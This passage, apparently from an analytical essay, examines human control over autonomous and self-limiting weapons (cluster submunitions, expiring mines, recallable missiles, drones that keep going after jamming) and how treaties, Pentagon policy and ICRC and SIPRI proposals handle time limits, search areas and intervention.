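The M85 has no sensors for finding a target. The CBU-105's submunitions search for armoured vehicles and select targets among them, and are also designed to destroy or deactivate themselves. Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians* quotes an information sheet in which the weapon's maker, Textron, promised that any unexploded warhead would soon become harmless, "leaving a clean battlefield". Human Rights Watch reported that the American government claimed a failure rate below 1%.

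The 2018 American paper cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions to support the idea that automated target detection can protect civilians, then gives the CBU-105 as an example. But the convention bans the CBU-105, because its ten canisters hold four submunitions each and the limit is nine. The convention is awkward support for this weapon, although the United States is not a party to it and was free to disagree with the limit.

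Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least six airstrikes in which the Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105. At least three of the strikes left canisters on the ground with submunitions still attached. After an attack on a cement factory's quarry in February 2016, workers photographed three such canisters, holding eight submunitions in total, and another unexploded submunition lying loose.

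If those nine came from a single bomb, 22.5% of its submunitions failed. This is not a measured failure rate, because the number of bombs is uncertain. But at a 1% failure rate, about 23 bombs would be expected to produce nine failures, and the investigators found remnants of only one bomb casing at the quarry.

The photographs are strong evidence that self-destruction failed, but weaker evidence that self-deactivation did, because a submunition with a dead battery looks the same as one that could still explode. Some or all of the nine may therefore have become harmless, as Textron promised, but a factory worker who found one would have no safe way to check.

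Apart from the problem of duds, the weapons used in Yemen struck places with no tanks, despite having sensors designed to detect tanks. Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles, damaged or otherwise, at any of the strike sites it documented. One attack, on the port town of Hodaida, injured a woman and two children in their homes. The sensors may have mistaken houses for tanks, but the submunitions may instead have exploded without detecting a target, or the coalition may have dropped the bombs in the wrong place.

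### Current policy on mines that expire

The United States has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, including those that switch themselves off. It relies on mines it calls "non-persistent." When it explained its 2020 landmine policy, the Department of Defense said there was a six in a million chance that an American mine would remain active after its set period.

In the hypothetical field of 10,000 mines, that would mean about a 6% chance that at least one stayed live. The true failure rate would have to be more than 160 times the estimate for the field to exceed the Protocol's limit of ten live mines. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects in *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* that the United States last produced these mines in 1997 and that failure rates in such old stock are unpredictable. That is a good reason to test them again, but an error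 as large as the one in the M85's advertised rate would still leave American mines well inside the limit.

A stronger objection, from the Stimson Center, is that an active anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Self-deactivation that always worked would shorten the period in which the mine could kill a child, but would not make the mine any more selective during that period.

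According to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, a memorandum of 2 December 2025 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American landmines and let senior regional commanders decide where and when to use non-persistent ones. It also ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days, a period that ended in early March 2026. It is unclear what the review recommended.

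### Stopping force and starting it

A self-destruct timer and a target-seeking sensor have different effects when they fail. If the timer on a mine never runs out, the mine is as dangerous as one without a timer. But a sensor that mistakes a bus for a tank makes the weapon attack people who might otherwise have been safe. A timer that runs out too early can also lead to deaths, since the tanks may get through to the bridge, but it does not direct force at anyone.

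The legal questions differ too. Distinction and proportionality govern attacks, so a commander who relies on a sensor to pick targets has to consider what it might pick. With a timer, the commander has to consider how long the danger should last, how often the timer fails and who will find the munitions that are left. None of these questions depends on whether a machine can recognise a lawful target.

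One way to draw the line is to ask whether force would go ahead if the function did nothing. If a mine's timer does nothing, the mine stays armed. A target-seeking submunition attacks only if its sensor detects a target, so the sensor starts the attack. The test also handles mixed cases, such as a missile that is flying toward a vehicle a soldier chose but has a sensor that turns it away if the vehicle looks like a bus. The sensor has to recognise a bus, but it can only stop an attack that a person started. If it makes a mistake, the missile either hits what it would have hit anyway or turns away from a tank.

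Functions that only stop force can still cause harm. A mine that destroys itself explodes, and someone may be walking past when it does. People may also use a weapon more freely because it will expire. Amended Protocol II allows self-destructing mines in places where it would forbid other anti-personnel mines without a fence, and the Pentagon's policy also gives commanders more freedom because the mines expire. A commander who lays 10,000 expiring mines instead of five plain ones could leave ten live mines after 120 days rather than five, and would put far more people at risk in the first month.

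The exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions seems not to fit this distinction, because it requires a submunition to find its own target as well as to be able to destroy and deactivate itself. Under a treaty that many states wrote to protect civilians, autonomous target selection thus counts in a weapon's favour. This supports the American position more strongly than anything in the rules on mines and torpedoes does.

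Its strength depends on what the negotiators were comparing these weapons with. A submunition that explodes only over a detected vehicle is more restrained than an M85, which explodes wherever it lands. But compared with a missile fired by a soldier who has already identified a tank, it leaves the choice of target to a sensor. The treaty addresses the harm from area bombardment and duds, and an exemption from its ban doesn't make every use of an exempt weapon lawful. Norwegian People's Aid recommends sensor-fuzed weapons as an alternative to cluster munitions, presumably meaning those that meet the exemption. That fits its concern about what remains on the ground, but someone concerned mainly with who chooses the target could reasonably reject the advice.

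The exemption also treats self-destruction and target detection as separate requirements. The ban covers the M85, which can destroy itself but cannot detect a target. It also covers the CBU-105, which has both functions but carries too many submunitions. Self-destruction deals with submunitions that never exploded, while the limit of nine restricts how many wrong targets one munition can hit if its sensors are poor. If every leftover submunition in Yemen had destroyed itself on time, farmers and factory workers would have been safer afterwards, but the people in Hodaida would still have been hurt during the attack.

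## Redirecting or calling off a munition in flight

If a war ends on the second day, a mine with a one-week timer stays dangerous for several more days because the timer cannot respond to the war ending. The same problem can arise within minutes for a munition in flight. A commander might launch a missile at an enemy headquarters and then learn that the two sides have agreed to a cease-fire. The outcome then depends on whether anyone can still signal the missile, and on what the missile does if nobody can.

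### Data links and onboard functions

People can keep some control over a munition after launch in two ways, which the debate often runs together. They can send it commands through a data link, such as a satellite connection. Or they can rely on an onboard function, which uses the munition's own sensors and programming and needs no further signal. A munition can have either, both or neither:

| Combination | Example | What can change its path after release |
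|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unguided shell | Nothing that people control |
| Link only | Hand-flown attack drone | The pilot's commands, while the link lasts |
| Onboard function only | Javelin anti-tank missile | Its own tracking of the vehicle a soldier chose |
| Both | Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile | Its own navigation, and commands sent by satellite |

The American list of "smart" weapons from 2018 includes both munitions that operators can redirect or call off in flight and munitions that they can't. The laser spot that guides most Hellfires gives operators much the same control as a data link would, but they can't call off a Javelin after launch.

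Links and onboard functions also let a munition respond to different kinds of change. A link can pass on what people have learned since launch, such as news of a cease-fire or a correction to an intelligence report. An onboard function can respond only to what its sensors and clock measure. A seeker cannot detect a cease-fire, but it may detect that a target tank has moved when an officer at a distant headquarters does not know, so links and seekers are poor substitutes for each other.

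### Tomahawk, Storm Shadow and Brimstone

The Tomahawk Block IV entered the American fleet in 2004. According to *Tomahawk*, a page from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the missile follows its route using several guidance systems. Operators can redirect it in flight through a two-way satellite link, either to any of 15 alternate targets stored in advance or to any GPS coordinates. It can also circle over an area and send back pictures of the damage from an earlier strike. At about 880 kilometres per hour, it takes about 68 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, so a commander has some time to use the link.

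*Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, from the military news service DVIDS, quotes the Tactical Tomahawk programme's manager as saying that the missile's data link "gives commanders targeting flexibility". Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a missile fired from a destroyer changed targets in flight, sent a picture to fleet headquarters and circled to await instructions. The manufacturer announced this result. The test shows that the link can work, but not how often it would work against an enemy trying to jam it.

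NAVAIR describes redirecting the missile, which is slightly different from calling off an attack. Operators could presumably call off an attack by sending the missile to coordinates in the open sea, if it had enough fuel to get there. They could also use the data link to start an unplanned attack. If they divert the missile from a bunker to a vehicle that has just appeared, they are making a new targeting decision, perhaps in a few minutes, and have to consider distinction, proportionality and precautions again. The link increases human control in both cases, but it spares people only when operators use it to call off the attack.

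Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile, can abandon an attack without a human command. According to public accounts, planners program the target before the flight, and nobody can change it after release. Near the target, an infrared camera compares the scene with a stored image. If the missile cannot recognise the target and the risk of collateral damage is high, it flies to a crash point that planners chose beforehand.

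This check can prevent some accidents that a person at headquarters would never notice, such as a navigation error in the last minute. It would not stop an attack after a cease-fire, because the enemy headquarters would still match the stored image and Storm Shadow would destroy it. The crash point is also a risk, because a heavy missile still comes down there and the planners have to predict that the place will be empty.

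Brimstone, a smaller British missile, was designed to find its own targets, using radar to search for armoured vehicles. Britain later added human control through a laser-guided mode, in which someone marks the target with a laser spot. It did so largely because its rules of engagement in Afghanistan (the orders governing when forces may use force) called for a person in the loop. The radar mode remained available, so how much control a crew has over the missile depends partly on which mode its orders allow.

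This makes it hard to say how autonomous Brimstone is. *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* cites Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, as calling it the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukrainian conflict up to then. He was presumably describing the radar mode, since a missile that follows someone's laser spot is not close to fully autonomous.

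### A cease-fire after launch

In 2018, the United States used a cease-fire as its example of an authorized attack becoming an unintended engagement. Unlike most accidents, such an engagement involves no malfunction or human mistake, since the approval was reasonable at the time.

There are three ways to deal with this, none of which relies on better target recognition:

- a recall signal, which a person sends when the attack is no longer wanted;
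- a time limit, after which the munition stops attacking;
- a request for instructions, which the munition sends before it attacks.

Suppose a loitering munition searches an area for up to four hours, with a 10% chance of finding and attacking a target in each half-hour. A cease-fire begins after one hour, while the munition is still searching. Its data link, if it has one, works throughout 80% of flights and fails throughout the rest. The operators hear about the cease-fire immediately and always give the right answer. The designs then compare as follows:

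| Design | Chance of an unwanted attack after the cease-fire | Chance of an intended attack if the war goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour limit, no link | 47% | 57% |
| Two-hour limit, no link | 19% | 34% |
| Four-hour limit with a recall signal | 9% | 57% |
| Four-hour limit with a request; attacks if there is no answer | 9% | 57% |
| Four-hour limit with a request; holds fire if there is no answer | 0% | 46% |

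No enemy can jam the time limit. Halving the search time more than halves the chance of an unwanted attack, but it also stops many attacks that the commander would still want. A recall signal stops only the unwanted ones. Combining the recall signal with the two-hour limit would cut the chance of an unwanted attack to about 4%, without stopping any more intended attacks than the limit does alone.

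A request for instructions does no better than a recall signal if the munition attacks when it gets no answer, at least with perfect operators. With real ones it might, because a recall signal depends on somebody remembering that the munition is still in the air, whereas a request reminds them. (How carefully people answer such requests is a separate matter.)

A munition that holds fire when it gets no answer never attacks without a person's agreement, but the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If the link failed on half of all flights, the chance of an intended attack would fall from 46% to 28%. Commanders facing heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to prefer a munition that attacks when it gets no answer, even though they could not stop it if the link failed.

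### The time requirement in the Pentagon's directive

After its cease-fire example, the American paper cites a rule from the Department of Defense directive. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish an engagement within the intended time and area or, if it cannot, will stop or request operator input.

The Department of Defense's older directive referred only to time and called for measures that would "ensure" the result. In his annotations for CNAS, Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 version added the geographic limit and left room for other constraints. It also replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle, but it leaves officials to judge how much confidence is sufficient.

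The rule lets designers choose whether a weapon ends the engagement or gets human input. A weapon with no data link can comply by ending the engagement itself, so the rule does not require that anyone be able to call off an attack. A shell that lands within a minute will usually comply without any special mechanism.

Whether the rule solves the cease-fire problem depends on whether it refers to the commander's intentions at launch or the commander's present intentions. If it means intentions at launch, a missile that arrives on schedule complies even if the war ended halfway through its flight. The same missile does not comply if the rule means present intentions, but it would need a link to receive any change in them. The wording allows either reading, but the first seems more likely because engineers can build and test a weapon that keeps to a schedule, and they cannot build one that follows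 its commander's changing intentions without a link. On that reading, the time requirement reduces the cease-fire problem by shortening the period in which things can change, but does not solve it.

Another part of the directive comes closer to requiring a way to intervene. One of the Pentagon's AI principles is that systems should be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". This would cover a munition that started circling a school. It less clearly covers a missile on course for a headquarters that its users no longer want to destroy, because the missile is still doing what they intended when they launched it.

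The directive also requires designers to consider the consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" and to provide appropriate cybersecurity. This applies to a link because an enemy who could imitate the recall signal could cancel attacks, and one who could imitate a redirection order could do much more harm. A link therefore increases the commander's control only if no one outside the commander's side can use it.

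These rules may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update to the directive to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A missile that nobody can recall might meet that description if the right officer approved its launch. Outsiders will also find it difficult to judge how the Pentagon applies any new wording. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons, so the public does not know what time limits Pentagon reviewers have accepted.

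### Drones in Ukraine that keep going after jamming

The war in Ukraine has made the loss of a data link an everyday problem. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a continuous link. A mission with one small attack drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of the drones crash or drift off course.

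One response to jamming is a drone that can finish the attack by itself once its pilot has chosen a target. If the link is cut on the final approach, the drone keeps following the chosen vehicle and strikes it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone would be semi-autonomous as long as it could engage only the vehicle the pilot selected. If it lost that vehicle and attacked another of the same type, it would have selected a target itself.

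Supporters can say that the drone carries out a decision that people have already made. The commander approved the attack and the pilot identified the vehicle, and the enemy's jamming changed neither decision. Without the onboard function, the drone might miss the tank and land with its explosives on a house. The pilot of an ordinary drone can't call off the attack after losing the link either, so the function seems to improve the result without reducing human control.

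The weakness in this argument is that an ordinary drone usually fails when it loses its link. Neither pilot can intervene after that, but the ordinary drone's attack probably ends, while a drone with the function probably completes its attack. This matters if the pilot was about to abort. A drone's camera gives its best view of the target in the last few seconds, when a pilot who mistook a civilian van for a military one is most likely to notice. If the link is already lost, the function completes the mistaken attack just as it would a correct one. With the function, human control also ends whenever the enemy's jamming takes effect, and a pilot who expects that at 100 metres may lose the link at two kilometres.

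That distance affects how serious the objection is. At 20 metres per second, a drone that loses its link 100 metres from the target flies on without supervision for five seconds. If it loses the link two kilometres away, it flies on for 100 seconds, which is long enough for a family to walk up to the vehicle or for its crew to surrender. One compromise would be to let a drone that loses its link finish the attack only if it is close to the target, and otherwise make it turn away. The commander would then limit unsupervised flight in advance, much as with a time limit on a loitering munition.

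Supporters of these drones often stress how much more frequently they hit. CSIS, which advocates that the American armed forces start experimenting with more autonomy now, gives no hit rate for attacks that continued after jamming. Anyone who offers such a rate should say which attacks it includes. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 lose their links before their pilots have chosen a target, and 48 of the other 60 hit. A manufacturer could truthfully report a hit rate of 80%, but a commander deciding how many drones to send would want to know that only 48% of the drones launched hit anything. Neither figure would show how many of the 48 attacks a pilot would have aborted if the link had held, which matters most for human control.

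It is also unclear how far autonomy has gone in Ukraine. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Yet it also describes the V2U as fully autonomous and later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". CSIS is more convincing when it says that narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, are already routine in Ukraine. Finishing an attack on a chosen target is also a narrow function, and evidence that a drone can do it would not show that the drone could safely choose the target.

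### Awareness, time and a working mechanism

A data link does not by itself enable a person to intervene. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with independent experts about civilian robots, lists three things that an operator needs:

- awareness of the situation;
- enough time to intervene;
- a mechanism for taking back control or deactivating the system, such as a communication link.

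An operator who lacks any one of these cannot intervene effectively. The Ukrainian pilot whose link has been cut may know that the van is civilian and have several seconds left, but has no way to redirect the munition or call it off. The person who controls a Tomahawk may have a perfect link and an hour to use it, but won't use it if nobody tells them about the cease-fire.

The time condition is easy to underestimate because it covers receiving the news and deciding what to do, as well as sending the order. Suppose news of a cease-fire takes ten minutes to reach the right headquarters, the officers there need five minutes to decide, and the order takes one minute to send and carry out. They can stop a missile only if it has at least 16 minutes left to fly when the cease-fire begins. On the Tomahawk's 68-minute flight, a cease-fire that began in the last 16 minutes, nearly a quarter of the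 flight, would come too late. The same headquarters could never stop a shell that lands after one minute, and adding a data link would help only if someone nearer the target could use it.

The ICRC regards supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. Even these don't fully solve the problem, it says, partly because operators can trust a machine too much. It also accepts that limits on the task, area and duration can make the consequences of using a weapon more predictable. Its position implies that a time limit is useful, but that the user should also be able to intervene.

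The United States could object that this would rule out weapons that work under jamming, and that an enemy could then defeat a lawful attack by cutting the link. That is a real military disadvantage, as shown by the munition that holds fire when it gets no answer. But the ICRC does not claim that its minimum has no disadvantages. It doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", and a commander who expects to lose contact with a weapon over a busy town knows beforehand that one of the conditions will probably not be met.

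The ICRC notes that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe. The comparison supports its case, but missiles are more difficult. A factory robot can usually fail safely by stopping, but a missile in the air cannot stop, so somebody has to choose where it will come down, either before launch, as with Storm Shadow's crash point, or in the minutes after the order to call it off.

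## Whether a commander's intent can be fixed in advance

Whoever chooses a cruise missile's crash point before the flight has to predict who will be there when the missile comes down. All limits set in advance depend on similar predictions. The American case for autonomy does too, because a weapon can carry out a commander's intent only if someone can express that intent in settings the weapon will follow.

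The commander behind the hill wants to stop the tanks and spare the village. Part of this is easy to turn into settings, such as a stretch of road to search, a ten-minute limit and a profile for tanks. Other parts are harder because the commander may never have put them into words. Most commanders would not want the shells to hit a tank whose crew has climbed out with their hands up, or one that has broken down and is blocking the road for the others, but few orders mention either case.

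### Targets the commander knows and targets nobody has seen

In the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a paper on eleven principles that the GGE had adopted, American officials listed three ways to use autonomous functions:

- to strike a specific target or group of targets that a commander has already chosen;
- to inform a commander's decision about what to strike;
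- to select and engage targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon.

The argument from intent is strongest when the commander has already chosen a target. The commander wants to hit a particular object, so the weapon's settings only have to identify it, and anyone can check afterwards whether the weapon hit it.

A machine that informs a commander's decision helps to shape the intent as well as carry it out. Suppose a computer marks a lorry as a mobile command post and the commander orders a strike on it. If the computer was wrong, a missile that destroys the lorry still does what the commander intended, but that intent was based on an error. The United States accepts that a commander cannot simply trust such an assessment. The machine's error rate and the urgency of the decision matter, and so does the weight the commander gives the assessment against other information.

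For targets the commander did not know of, the intent is only a description, such as "any tank in this valley". The commander has formed no wish about the particular vehicle the weapon finds, so deciding whether the attack matched their intent requires asking what they would have said if shown that vehicle first.

The United States claims that autonomous functions improve accuracy and reliability against a chosen target, but for unknown targets it says only that using such weapons can be lawful. A commander can respect the principle of distinction by confining the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective or, if the weapon selects targets reliably enough, by directing it at a kind of target that is military. The American example of the second method is an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles heading toward a vehicle.

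That example is well chosen, because the crew would want the system to stop every incoming rocket, and hardly any fact about a particular rocket could change their minds. An unknown target is therefore a problem only when the description leaves out something the commander would have cared about. A description of vehicles on a road leaves out many such things.

### What the settings leave out

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, examines these omissions and describes three difficulties, which arise at different points between the commander's intent and the explosion.

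A target profile consists of measurements, while the law uses categories that require judgment. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A sensor can measure heat, weight, speed, shape or radio emissions. These are fairly good evidence of an object's nature, but much weaker evidence of how people are using it, and almost no evidence of what the enemy plans to do with it. A bridge gives the same readings whether or not an army is about to cross it. Measuring an object also cannot establish the military advantage of destroying it, because that depends on what is happening elsewhere in the war.

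Proportionality is even harder to put into a weapon's settings, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. At a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in 2019, some experts thought that sufficiently advanced weapons might one day overcome this obstacle. Others thought that IHL requires people to make these judgments however good the technology becomes.

Boulanin and colleagues add that a person can choose not to shoot even when the law would allow it. Engineers might program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but that covers only the one form of restraint they thought of, whereas a soldier may spare an enemy for a reason nobody foresaw.

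Circumstances can also change after people have chosen the settings. The cease-fire is the extreme case, but smaller changes, such as enemy soldiers leaving a house, are more common. Engineers may also have fixed the target profile years before the commander picked the search area. IHL requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but people who cannot see the target will rarely find this out.

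How far ahead the commander must judge depends partly on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers everything in its area that fits the target profile. The commander's judgment at activation therefore has to hold for every target the weapon might find until it stops. On another interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. That would shorten the attack, but there may be no person present to make a judgment when it starts.

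Finally, a weapon may behave in ways its users did not expect, even if the settings were right and nothing has changed. A system that follows fixed rules can surprise them because they know the rules but not everything it will encounter. If the system keeps learning in the field, they may not know the rules either.

Several systems can also cause trouble together even when each follows its instructions. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, gives the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the US financial regulator, a trading program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and other firms' high-speed programs reacted to it. Other investigators blamed a trader in London. Cook, an Air Force lawyer, worries that opposing autonomous weapons could similarly react to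 each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Did the United States assume its conclusion?

The American paper on human-machine interaction came before the GGE in August 2018, and critics objected the same week. Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, a commentary for Reaching Critical Will, complained that the United States assumes its weapons will do what a commander wants, even if nobody controls the targeting or the attack. If that is right, the American argument is circular, because it concludes that autonomous weapons increase human control by assuming that they do what people want, which is the point in dispute.

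Acheson supports the doubt by citing warnings from programmers. One, Ellen Ullman, had said of fatal accidents with self-driving cars that human agency recedes as algorithms start to create new algorithms. This is a serious worry about weapons that learn, but it applies less to a seeker that compares readings with a fixed signature, the kind of weapon the United States had named.

Acheson's charge of circularity weakens a factual claim the United States made in 2018 much more than the requirement it proposed in 2020. The requirement was that autonomous weapons "should" carry out the intent of commanders to comply with IHL. It does not assume that weapons can do this, since a weapon that cannot should not enter service. But in 2018 the United States had claimed that smart weapons had already increased the control that states exercise, and that claim needs evidence that the weapons meet the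 requirement.

The United States replies that people can make weapons perform as expected. It calls for realistic testing before a weapon enters service, training and certification for operators, and controls that show clearly what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. For weapons that find their own targets, it also suggests monitoring them during use and warning civilian ships and aircraft.

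Testing is a good way to address unexpected behaviour, but it does much less about the difference between a target profile and a legal category. Testers must decide beforehand which objects the weapon should attack. If they count every tank as a correct target, the weapon will pass even when it attacks a tank whose crew is surrendering. Commanders also cannot learn from testing what will change on the day of an attack.

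Even for behaviour, the amount of testing matters. If a sensor makes no false match in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true false-match rate is below 1%, as long as the trials resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use it. They may not: the M85 bomblet failed more often in Lebanon than it had in tests.

### Searching 4 square kilometres or 100

A false-match rate of 1% sounds low, but its consequences depend on how many civilian objects the sensor examines. Suppose a target-seeking munition flies over country with an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Each vehicle it scans has a 1% chance of matching the profile for a tank by mistake, whatever happened with the others. The munition attacks the first match and meets no real tank before that. If it searches A square kilometres, the chance of a wrongful attack is roughly:

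P = 1 − 0.99^(0.5 × A)

A search area of 4 square kilometres contains about two civilian vehicles, so the chance of a wrongful attack is about 2%. An area of 100 square kilometres contains about 50, and the chance rises to about 39%. The sensor is equally accurate in both cases, but by choosing the larger area the commander exposes more civilian vehicles to its errors.

A better sensor could also cut the risk of the large search to 2%, but its false-match rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,500. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need about 7,500 trials with no false matches. By contrast, an officer can reduce the search area on the day of the attack.

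Where there is traffic, a longer search raises the risk of a wrongful attack, just as a larger search area does. If 12 new civilian vehicles an hour enter the 4-square-kilometre area, a munition that circles over it for ten minutes will scan about four in all, and the chance of a wrongful attack is about 4%. If it circles for four hours, it will scan about 50, and the chance rises back to 39%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the munition does not meet a real tank first. Suppose the 100 square kilometres hold as many tanks as civilian vehicles, in random positions, and the sensor recognises 90% of the tanks. The munition will then almost always find a tank before it mistakes a civilian vehicle for one, and the chance that its one attack hits a civilian vehicle is only about 1%. The risk is greatest when the tanks have already left, but commanders have the most reason to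 order a wide search when they are unsure where the tanks are.

The United States lists most of these quantities among the factors commanders should consider when they estimate civilian harm. The list covers the civilians in the area while the weapon operates, how well the weapon selects military targets, how many such targets are there, and how effective any precautions are. So American officials and their critics could agree on the calculation and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

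Small search areas look even better for two further reasons. First, the 1% rate might be wrong. If the true rate were 10%, the small search would carry a 19% risk of a wrongful attack, and the large one would almost certainly end in one. Second, mistakes may cluster. If the sensor nearly always mistakes one local type of quarry lorry for a target, and never mistakes anything else, the average rate is misleading, and a commander who knows the area can keep the weapon away from the quarry.

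But dividing a large search into small ones does not by itself reduce the risk. Twenty-five searches of 4 square kilometres, covering the same ground, together still expose about 50 vehicles and carry the same 39% chance of at least one wrongful attack. The limit helps only if somebody uses it to choose better places to search, or looks again before each search and sometimes cancels the search.

### Limits on the weapon, the place and the user's absence

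Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control. People can limit the weapon itself, through its target types, search area, operating time, explosive effects and fail-safe mechanisms. They can control the environment, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone for civilian ships. And they can supervise the weapon and keep the ability to intervene. The two groups of experts at the 2019 workshop disagreed about technology, but both accepted these three kinds of control as a minimum.

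Each kind of control changes a different part of the calculation. Applied to the search of 100 square kilometres, again with invented numbers, they might work like this:

| Kind of control | Example | Chance of a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search all 100 square kilometres | 39% |
| Weapon | Search only 4 square kilometres | 2% |
| Weapon | Narrow the profile so that one civilian vehicle in 1,000 matches | 5% |
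| Environment | Keep nine out of ten civilian vehicles away | 5% |
| Supervision | Have someone who stops half of the false matches | 22% |

Combining the controls helps: with the narrower profile and nine-tenths of the traffic gone, the chance falls to about 0.5%. These numbers do not show which control works best in practice. But a narrower profile will miss more real tanks, and an army may be unable to close a road in enemy territory.

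Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will often be enough. Like the ICRC in its 2026 paper, they have more confidence in a target profile that covers only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. If the target is a bridge, they think users would also need real-time control of the surroundings. They conclude that IHL seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

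Cook proposes a more flexible test of meaningful human control, with three factors:

- time: how long the weapon might go on attacking after people have lost the ability to abort or divert it;
- geography: how large the area is in which it might attack, and what kind of area it is;
- discernment: how well it distinguishes between targets and circumstances before it attacks.

A weapon that does badly on one or two of the factors can still pass if it does well enough on the rest. Cook applies the test to three weapons, one of them a planned uncrewed submarine hunter from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency:

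| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Practically unlimited | A few feet for each mine, but often large fields | Very low | Likely to fail unless soldiers keep it away from civilians and remove it later |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Several minutes | About 100 kilometres, high in the air | High, because it tracks a designated aircraft | Much better than the mine |
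| DARPA's submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably narrow target criteria | Somewhere in between |

Cook's test has a clear advantage over Sharkey's conditions for human control. An unguided shell fails Sharkey's conditions because nobody can abort it in flight, but it could pass Cook's test because it lands quickly and in a small area. Designers can also use the test to decide what to change. The submarine hunter, for example, would score better if it had to check in with an operator regularly or patrol a smaller area.

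Cook admits that the test leaves a large grey area, that states would probably exploit it, and that people could argue endlessly about how to weigh the factors. He replies that proportionality is just as vague and that lawyers are used to balancing tests. That is true, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks states already abuse that vagueness.

Better discernment cannot always make up for a longer operating time. In the calculation above, halving the false-match rate offsets a doubling of the number of vehicles, but the calculation covers only mistaken matches. A submarine hunter with perfect sensors could correctly identify an enemy submarine on day 80 and attack it a month after the war had ended. Time limits and human contact therefore need minimum requirements of their own, which should apply however high a weapon scores for discernment.

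These limits leave less for the machine to decide. If the commander has just had a report that the column is on a road, and confines the search to 4 square kilometres of that road for ten minutes, the target is hardly unknown any more. The argument from intent is then nearly as strong as it was for a chosen target, because of the limits and what the commander knows, even though the seeker does the same thing as before.

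### Subordinates also act on intent

Commanders sent people to find unknown targets long before they had machines to do it. An officer who orders a patrol to destroy any tanks in a valley cannot know which tanks it will find. A supporter of autonomous weapons can reasonably ask why the same order is acceptable for a patrol but not for a munition.

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, the American law professor Corn (2016) argues that soldiers have always been autonomous weapon systems, because they reason for themselves in battle and no training removes the risk that one of them will commit a crime. The law accepts that risk because soldiers act under responsible command. Corn concludes that nobody should demand zero risk from a machine, and he considers an outright ban unrealistic.

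Corn nevertheless wants more confidence in the machine than in the soldier, partly because a commander keeps shaping soldiers after basic training, through further training, discipline and personal example. A field commander has no such influence over an autonomous weapon. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent into combat straight from basic training, and adds that even this soldier would start to absorb the unit's culture on arrival. He would therefore move the main effort to development and purchasing, and would make the officials who approve a weapon criminally responsible for failures they should have foreseen. This implies that much of the intent the weapon carries out comes from those officials, and that the field commander takes it on trust.

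Corn also thinks machines can warrant more confidence than people, because experts can inspect and debug software but cannot see a hidden flaw in a person's judgment. This seems plausible for software that follows fixed rules but doubtful for machine learning, which Boulanin and colleagues describe as often neither predictable nor explainable.

The comparison runs into more trouble over what a subordinate does with an order. Under what US Army doctrine calls "mission command", commanders explain what they want to achieve and leave their subordinates to work out how. Corn gives the example of a unit ordered to break through an obstacle so that friendly forces can advance. If those forces find a way around the obstacle, a sensible sergeant will ask whether to carry on. The order can be incomplete because the person receiving it understands its purpose.

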